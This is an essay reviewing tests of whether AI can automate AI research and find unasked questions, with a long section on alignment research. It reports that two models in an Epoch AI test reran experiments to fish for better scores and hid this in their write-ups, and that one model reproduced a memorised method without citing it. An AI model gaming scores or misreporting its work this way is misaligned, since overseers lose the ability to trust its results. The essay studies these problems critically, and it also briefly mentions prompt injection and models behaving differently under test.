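*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that combines carrying out research with rediscovery. The research organisation Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a language model behaves. The models had to develop the idea, run the experiments and write up the results. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. That method had appeared too recently for either model to have read about it.

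On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI excluded gains from repeated runs and adjusted for the method's slower training. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and in their reports they hid this or mentioned it only in passing. Fable 5 had written that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

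Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher. It had apparently memorised the published method and rebuilt part of it without citing it. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that models were getting better at invention.

The test covers one method from one paper, and Epoch AI chose the problem, so it doesn't show whether a model would find a good question. It also cannot fully separate having an idea from making it work, because even a model given the original paper's text failed to match the paper's result.

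Automation may make it easier to test many ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the two studies of human and model ideas, describes a system that carries out hundreds of a model's ideas in parallel. It works on problems where a program can measure success, such as making training more efficient. The behaviour of Epoch AI's models suggests that people would still need to check how the system got its best scores.

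### A hypothesis confirmed in the laboratory

In biology, developers typically test only the most promising item on a tool's list in the laboratory. A success shows that the tool can produce a correct hypothesis but reveals nothing about the rest of the list. The best-known recent case also shows how hard it can be to decide whether a hypothesis was new.

José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study small pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. They wanted to know how identical pieces had reached very different species. Their experiments had shown that the particles can acquire tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and that the tail determines which species a particle can enter. They had not published this finding when they asked Google's Co-Scientist the same question. Within about two days, the system produced a list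 of hypotheses and ranked their explanation first.

The hypothesis was correct, and the model could not have read the result. But a 2023 paper by the same team had already reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages, and the researchers had included it in the material they gave the system. Critics therefore argued that the system had been given almost everything it needed. In 2023, the researchers had thought a particle could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and the system may not have picked up that assumption. Penadés thinks the necessary facts had all been published, but separately, and that the system put them together.

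Both sides may be right, since Swanson's own discoveries were of this kind. The case is good evidence that a language model can make such a connection when an expert supplies the question and some of the right papers. It is much weaker evidence that a model can find gaps, because Penadés had already found this one.

### A recommended protocol

A few tests together would give a reasonable picture of whether a tool works, but no single test is enough. The developers should first fix the tool's settings and write down what counts as a match. They can then run the removal test, adjusting the tool on one set of removed topics and reporting results only for another. Next, they should run a time-sliced test with a cut-off later than the training data of any language model involved. If a tool fails both tests, there is little reason to spend researchers' time on its suggestions.

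A tool that passes should then compete on the current literature against several other sources of questions, with perhaps 80 questions from each:

| Source of questions | What it means if the tool does better |
|---|---|
| Random candidates from the same corpus | The tool is better than chance |
| Unlinked concepts with the most shared neighbours | The tool's more complicated parts are useful |
| A language model asked for many questions at once | The tool adds something to the model |
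| Researchers in the field | The tool adds something to what people can already do |

For a fair comparison, the researchers in the control group should work on the same topics as the tool, with access to the same papers and several weeks to read them. If the tool picks its best questions from thousands, each researcher should be able to write a dozen and submit the best. They should not use the tool or another language model. They should also write their questions before starting any research on them, so that they can't improve the wording with hindsight.

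All the questions then go through the same search for existing answers and the same expert ratings, with their sources hidden. The main result should be the share of each source's original questions that are unanswered, sound and worth asking. An average rating of only the questions that passed would hide how many had failed.

If 20% of the researchers' questions pass and 40% of the tool's do, a study needs about 80 questions from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Carrying out all 160 at 100 hours each would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Most developers will be able to carry out only a sample. They should choose it at random from each source's surviving questions, because taking only the top-rated ones would test the raters as well as the tool. The people doing the work should be free to choose their own methods, so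 that a good question doesn't fail because of one bad method.

The remaining questions can go into a registry, with a random half published and the rest kept secret. Somebody other than the developers should do the scoring and release the complete list at the end, including the questions that turned out to be worthless.

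## Gap-finding applied to AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even when those systems become more capable than the people supervising them. The field is young and has no agreed list of open problems, so a tool that could find its unasked questions would be useful. The field's literature is also unusually hard to search.

Much alignment research never appears in a journal or at a conference. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, but only 707 preprints. They note that researchers also share ideas in talks, semi-public notes and instant messages, which a program can't easily search. AI companies employ many alignment researchers and publish only some of their findings, so a question may look open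 although a company has already answered it. Different groups also use different terms for the same problem.

A published answer also may not settle the question. Alignment researchers often need to show that a system will not do something harmful. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls this an evidence-of-absence problem. A hundred tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and they are even weaker evidence if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share could be as high as 28%. Still, a gap-finder that treats every question with a published answer as closed will probably discard some that are open. Nine of the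 ten papers did discuss remaining risks or limitations, so a program that extracts stated gaps would have plenty to collect.

### Maps of the field

Kirchner and colleagues made the first large map of alignment research. They embedded the title and abstract of each forum post and preprint. A program then divided the articles into five clusters, which they labelled alignment foundations (988 articles), value alignment (670), tool alignment (593), agent alignment (567) and governance (383). Tool alignment covered systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, which have since become central to the field. The program produces as many clusters as its users request, so the five clusters are not evidence that the field had five parts.

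The map shows a gap between theory, which appeared mostly on the forum, and applied work, which appeared mostly as preprints. The first version of the data also showed a false gap, a sharp fall in the number of alignment preprints after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues had started from somebody else's 2020 collection, which they suspected lacked recent papers. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers from their embeddings and added the ones it found. In the expanded data, the number of preprints rose as fast as the number of forum posts.

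A topic that is prominent in one corpus can look neglected in another. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from searches that ended in November 2023. The most common subject was noisy data and outliers. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an agent will accept correction and what happens if it can rewrite its own code. A gap-finder run only on these papers would flag such questions as neglected, although theoretical work of roughly this kind formed the largest cluster on Kirchner and colleagues' map. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that their review leaves out forum posts and may miss important preprints.

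Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has much broader coverage. Arb Research processed every alignment preprint it could find on the main server, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links by research agenda. Many entries list the agenda's critics and the problems the agenda is meant to solve, and some estimate how many people work on it. The review estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) and that over 500 "in some sense" work on adjusting current models' behaviour.

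Uneven staffing is the most visible gap this review reveals, but the assumptions it lists may be more useful. Its summary of work on adjusting current models includes about ten assumptions, such as that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. A program could search for papers that test each one. Arb Research also records projects that didn't work out, which partly makes up for failures going unpublished. But the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They say they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody could already write a paper about, so questions nobody has asked are the least likely to appear in such a review.

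### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped collaboration between researchers instead of topics. They selected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to classify them as safety, ethics or mixed. Safety papers covered subjects such as deceptive systems and loss of control, while ethics papers covered fairness, accountability and present harms. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between members of the same community.

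The divide is real, but that figure probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. These percentages give exactly 83.1% overall if every author belongs to one side. But 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so the calculation apparently either left them out or assigned them to a side.

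Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two communities depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network. Their test of distance gives somewhat better evidence of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

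The co-authorship map misses researchers who read and cite each other's work without writing papers together, and it excludes preprints and forum posts. It therefore gives a reason to look for complementary findings, as Swanson did with separate medical literatures, but doesn't show that any exist. Roytburg and Miller suggest several combinations. For example, interpretability methods, which safety researchers developed to examine a model's internal workings, might help auditors find social bias.

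### A table with nearly empty columns

Another way to map the field is to compare what researchers are doing with the problems they need to solve. In August 2026 an alignment researcher, with help from language models, made a table with research agendas as rows and open problems as columns. Each filled cell showed what kind of evidence an agenda offered on a problem, such as a theory, a simulation or an experiment. Four of the columns were nearly empty:

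| Column | Question | Where related work may be |
|---|---|---|
| Value referents | Whom or what do our values apply to if minds can change form? | Research on digital minds |
| Tiling | Can an agent trust a successor it cannot fully verify? | Work on self-modifying AI and on delegation |
| Acausal coordination | Can agents coordinate without communicating? | Decision theory, and game theory about programs that read each other's code |
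| Extrapolated volition | What would people want if they knew more and had thought longer? | Philosophy, and research on combining preferences |

The table's author suggested several explanations. Researchers might have neglected these problems, or shown that some no longer need solving. The relevant work might use other terms, or the author might have filled in the table wrongly.

The bottom row, which described the author's own research, had an entry in every column. The author attributed this to knowing that work well enough to connect it to each problem. If researchers from the other agendas filled in their own rows, many of the empty cells might fill up too. Some researchers would claim too much, so a second person should check that each piece of evidence addresses the problem in its column.

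The author also suggested at first that extrapolated volition might offer a way around five other problems and deserved another look. After readers commented, the author revised the table and the diagram of how the problems depend on each other, and by 22 August no longer considered extrapolated volition a separate route. Readers who knew the field had changed the table's most striking suggestion within weeks. If an automated tool produced the same table, it would need the same scrutiny, but few readers will check hundreds of empty cells that carefully.

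### Older work under other names

Differences in vocabulary have probably created many apparent gaps in alignment. *Alignment Gaps*, a post that takes its topics partly from a March 2024 course, argues that alignment preprints often overlook relevant academic research. It covers four topics:

| Alignment topic | Related academic research |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out how a neural network computes its answers | Formal verification: proving that a network has a given property |
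| Debate: two AI systems argue and a person judges | Argumentation games with exact rules for moves and winning |
| Value alignment: matching an AI's preferences to people's | Social choice theory: combining many people's preferences |
| Cooperative AI: getting AI systems to work together for people's benefit | Research on fair algorithmic decisions |

Debate is the clearest example. According to the post, the preprint that proposed debate as a safety method didn't mention about two decades of research on argumentation games, in which programs make claims and challenge them under formal rules. A program that read only alignment papers might report that nobody had specified rules for such a debate. Other researchers have since used argumentation theory to specify rules for AI debate.

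One commenter objected that this can be like criticising a paper on human psychology for not citing research on mice. A method for explaining a small decision tree may not help explain a large neural network. The post's author replied that researchers should at least look for related work and explain why it doesn't apply. That explanation can help a gap-finder identify a more precise gap. For example, "Can formal verification prove that a model is safe?" is too broad to be useful, but a researcher could investigate which properties it can prove for a network of a given size. The author admits to a bias towards formal methods, so the four pairs are best treated as leads.

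### Whether models can judge alignment proposals

Even after these checks, somebody has to decide which questions deserve attention. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether language models can do this for alignment. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for four-month projects in a fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted each proposal, added some questions of their own, and kept 45 in all. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question.

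Ten alignment researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the 135 proposals. For each question, four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that person's discussion.

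| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise in agreement from 53%, for all judgments before discussion, to 68%, for strongly confident judgments afterwards. Guessing would give 50%. Across all judgments, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among strongly confident judgments, it rose by nine points, but there were only about 60 to 75 comparisons in each group, so this could easily be chance. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, so if the gain is real, something in the conversations produced it.

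A language model classified 129 disagreements in the transcripts by their main cause. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal; in 6%, both found it confusing; and in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix all of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from how much weight people gave to importance, tractability and novelty. Talking can clarify these differences in judgment, but it gives people little reason to agree. The rest of the disagreements had other causes.

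To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. That estimate applies to unusually clear cases, since the same researchers were barely better than chance at predicting one another's first impressions.

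### How the models did

Nineteen models then predicted which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Results for seven of the models show where they went wrong:

| | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs answering different questions | 18 pairs answering the same question | Same 18 pairs, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |
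| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

When both proposals answered the same question, these models did worse than guessing. They tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, to near chance. With only 18 pairs, the exact numbers are unreliable, but the same pattern appeared in almost every model. A gap-finder that generates candidates from a prompt should therefore hide the prompt from the model that judges them.

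Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but most models did not improve consistently. Examples of the researchers' earlier judgments helped some models but not others, and the models often used them to form crude rules about, for example, which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51), yet the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own overall choices. Asking a model only which of two alignment questions is newer may therefore be more useful than asking which is better. The correlations could be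 off by about 0.2 either way, so this needs testing on other data.

### How much 92 pairs can show

The 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* independent pairs is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 60% on 92 pairs, the margin of error is ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Reducing it to 2.5 points, enough to tell a model at 60% from one at 65%, would therefore take 16 times as many pairs, or about 1,500.

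With 19 models, some should also score well by luck. If all had guessed independently, their scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the expected best score would have been about 60%. The actual scores averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the ranking of the models is almost worthless. Fable 5's 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions is better evidence of some ability, since guessing would rarely score that high.

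The pairs are not independent, because many share a proposal. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those pairs, 52 remain, on which researchers agreed about 70% of the time and Fable 5 scored 62%. The gap between people and the best model falls from 17 points to 8, well within the margin of error. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

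A larger test is possible but would take a lot of researchers' time. The four researchers assigned to each group of five questions spent two and a half hours reading and discussing the proposals, which comes to about 90 hours for the whole project. A test sixteen times as large would take about 1,440 hours. Making more pairs from the same proposals would take no extra researcher time, but each new pair would add less information than one with new proposals.

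The current test also gave people only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Models could not discuss the proposals with one another and revise their answers. The results suggest that most of the tested models matched these researchers' considered preferences little better than chance, though the best model may have done somewhat better.

A further problem for finding unasked questions is that the test starts from a question somebody has already posed. It also contains few proposals that no existing group would think of, because Baig and colleagues used similarity to the fellowship's human-written proposals as a sign of quality when choosing which to include. They acknowledge that this reduced novelty.

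In an informal trial in December 2025, the team picked its two favourites from 40 machine-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round for the fellowship, without telling the reviewers that a model had written them. None of the reviewers noticed. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The better result is respectable, but it reflects the team's judgment as well as the model's, because the team chose which proposals to enter.

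### Alignment problems with a score

Models do much better when an alignment problem has a measurable goal. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten failures that already have public tests, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find a training method that would fix it in a small open model. The agents read earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

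The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 achieves half of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

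For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities.

The comparison favours the agents because they tried many methods and learned from the results, while the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. Each winning agent method was also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure, so it benefited more from luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result still shows that agents can find good methods cheaply once someone has built reliable tests.

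The tests have to measure several aspects of the problem, or agents can appear to close a gap that remains open. When agents tried to reduce prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the text it is reading, one group had only one test to improve on. Its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others.

The agents' methods also stayed close to published work. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach from an earlier paper. In runs on another failure, five agents that started from five different human ideas had settled on similar methods after about 20 attempts. Starting from a human idea did not improve the final scores either.

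Two further runs required each method to seem surprising to an LLM judge. The winning methods were more novel, and matched or beat the original ones on the main score. In a separate audit that used conversations instead of fixed tests, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Requiring novelty can therefore push agents away from familiar work, but the methods they find may not do as well in other evaluations.

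### What this means for unasked alignment questions

Current models seem much more useful for answering measurable alignment questions than for choosing which questions to ask. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects used different tasks and standards of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured what happened when agents trained a model, while Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers. Many human ideas failed in the first project, which is a reason not to treat experts' preferences as the truth.

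The two approaches could check each other. Researchers and models could rank the 30 human ideas and a sample of the agents' methods before seeing any scores. If the researchers' rankings predicted the results better than the models' did, that would be a reason to trust the researchers more on questions that nobody can measure. If neither predicted the results well, a score on TASTE would matter less, whether low or high.

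Automated researchers need a benchmark to work towards, and a question nobody has asked doesn't have one. A gap-finder could help most by identifying harmful behaviour that nobody has learned to measure. Before automated researchers could look for a remedy, someone would have to define the behaviour, build several tests that measure it in different ways, and check that a model can't pass them by refusing to answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list unknown and rare failures among the main limits of their approach.

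Automated research may also change where the gaps are. If agents answer measurable questions within days, a growing share of the remaining questions will have no good measure, such as how to supervise a system whose work people can't evaluate. Gap-finding would then matter most where there is the least evidence to support models' judgment. Researchers might also start to favour measurable questions because the answers come faster, leaving the others more neglected than before.

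### A test for alignment

An easy first test could be to give a gap-finder only Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 corpus, whose papers and forum posts predate several of today's topics. One such topic is inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. The 2025 Shallow Review lists four papers on it. The gap-finder would do well if it suggested the question behind this method or another later topic.

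Current language models have been trained on text from after 2022, so a test of them has to use research that hasn't been published yet. The organisers could freeze a corpus of preprints, conference papers, company blogs and forum posts on 1 January 2027. They should include comments, which may contain the only published objection to an idea, and save a copy of every page, because authors revise their posts. Several language models, a simpler graph-based tool and a group of alignment researchers would then each write 80 questions from this corpus. The human group should include people from companies, universities and the ethics community, so that it represents more than one view of the field.

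An editor would rewrite every question in the same plain style to hide its source. Searchers would then prepare two versions of each question, one in the forum's vocabulary and another in the vocabulary of older academic fields. They would ask a contact at each large AI company whether anyone there had answered the question, tried to, or done neither. Companies might refuse to reply or have reasons to mislead, so the organisers should report the results both with and without the companies' answers.

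Four specialists would then rate each surviving question, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. They should rate only questions in their own area, because different expectations about how techniques behave were the largest source of disagreement in TASTE. If four sources supplied 320 questions in total and each specialist spent 20 minutes on a question, the ratings would take about 430 hours. The organisers should also publish the scores from before the discussions, so that readers can see how much the discussions changed them.

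Reviewers should screen any list for dangerous questions before it becomes public. They should also consider whether publishing a question could teach future models how to pass a safety test, since forum posts and papers often end up in training data.

The later follow-up should assess questions that have a workable measure separately from those that don't, because combining them would reward a tool for proposing whatever automated researchers can answer quickly. For the measurable questions, automated researchers could each spend 48 hours looking for an answer, which a hidden test would then check. For the rest, new specialists could review in 2030 what has happened since and judge which questions turned out to matter, still without knowing where each question came from.
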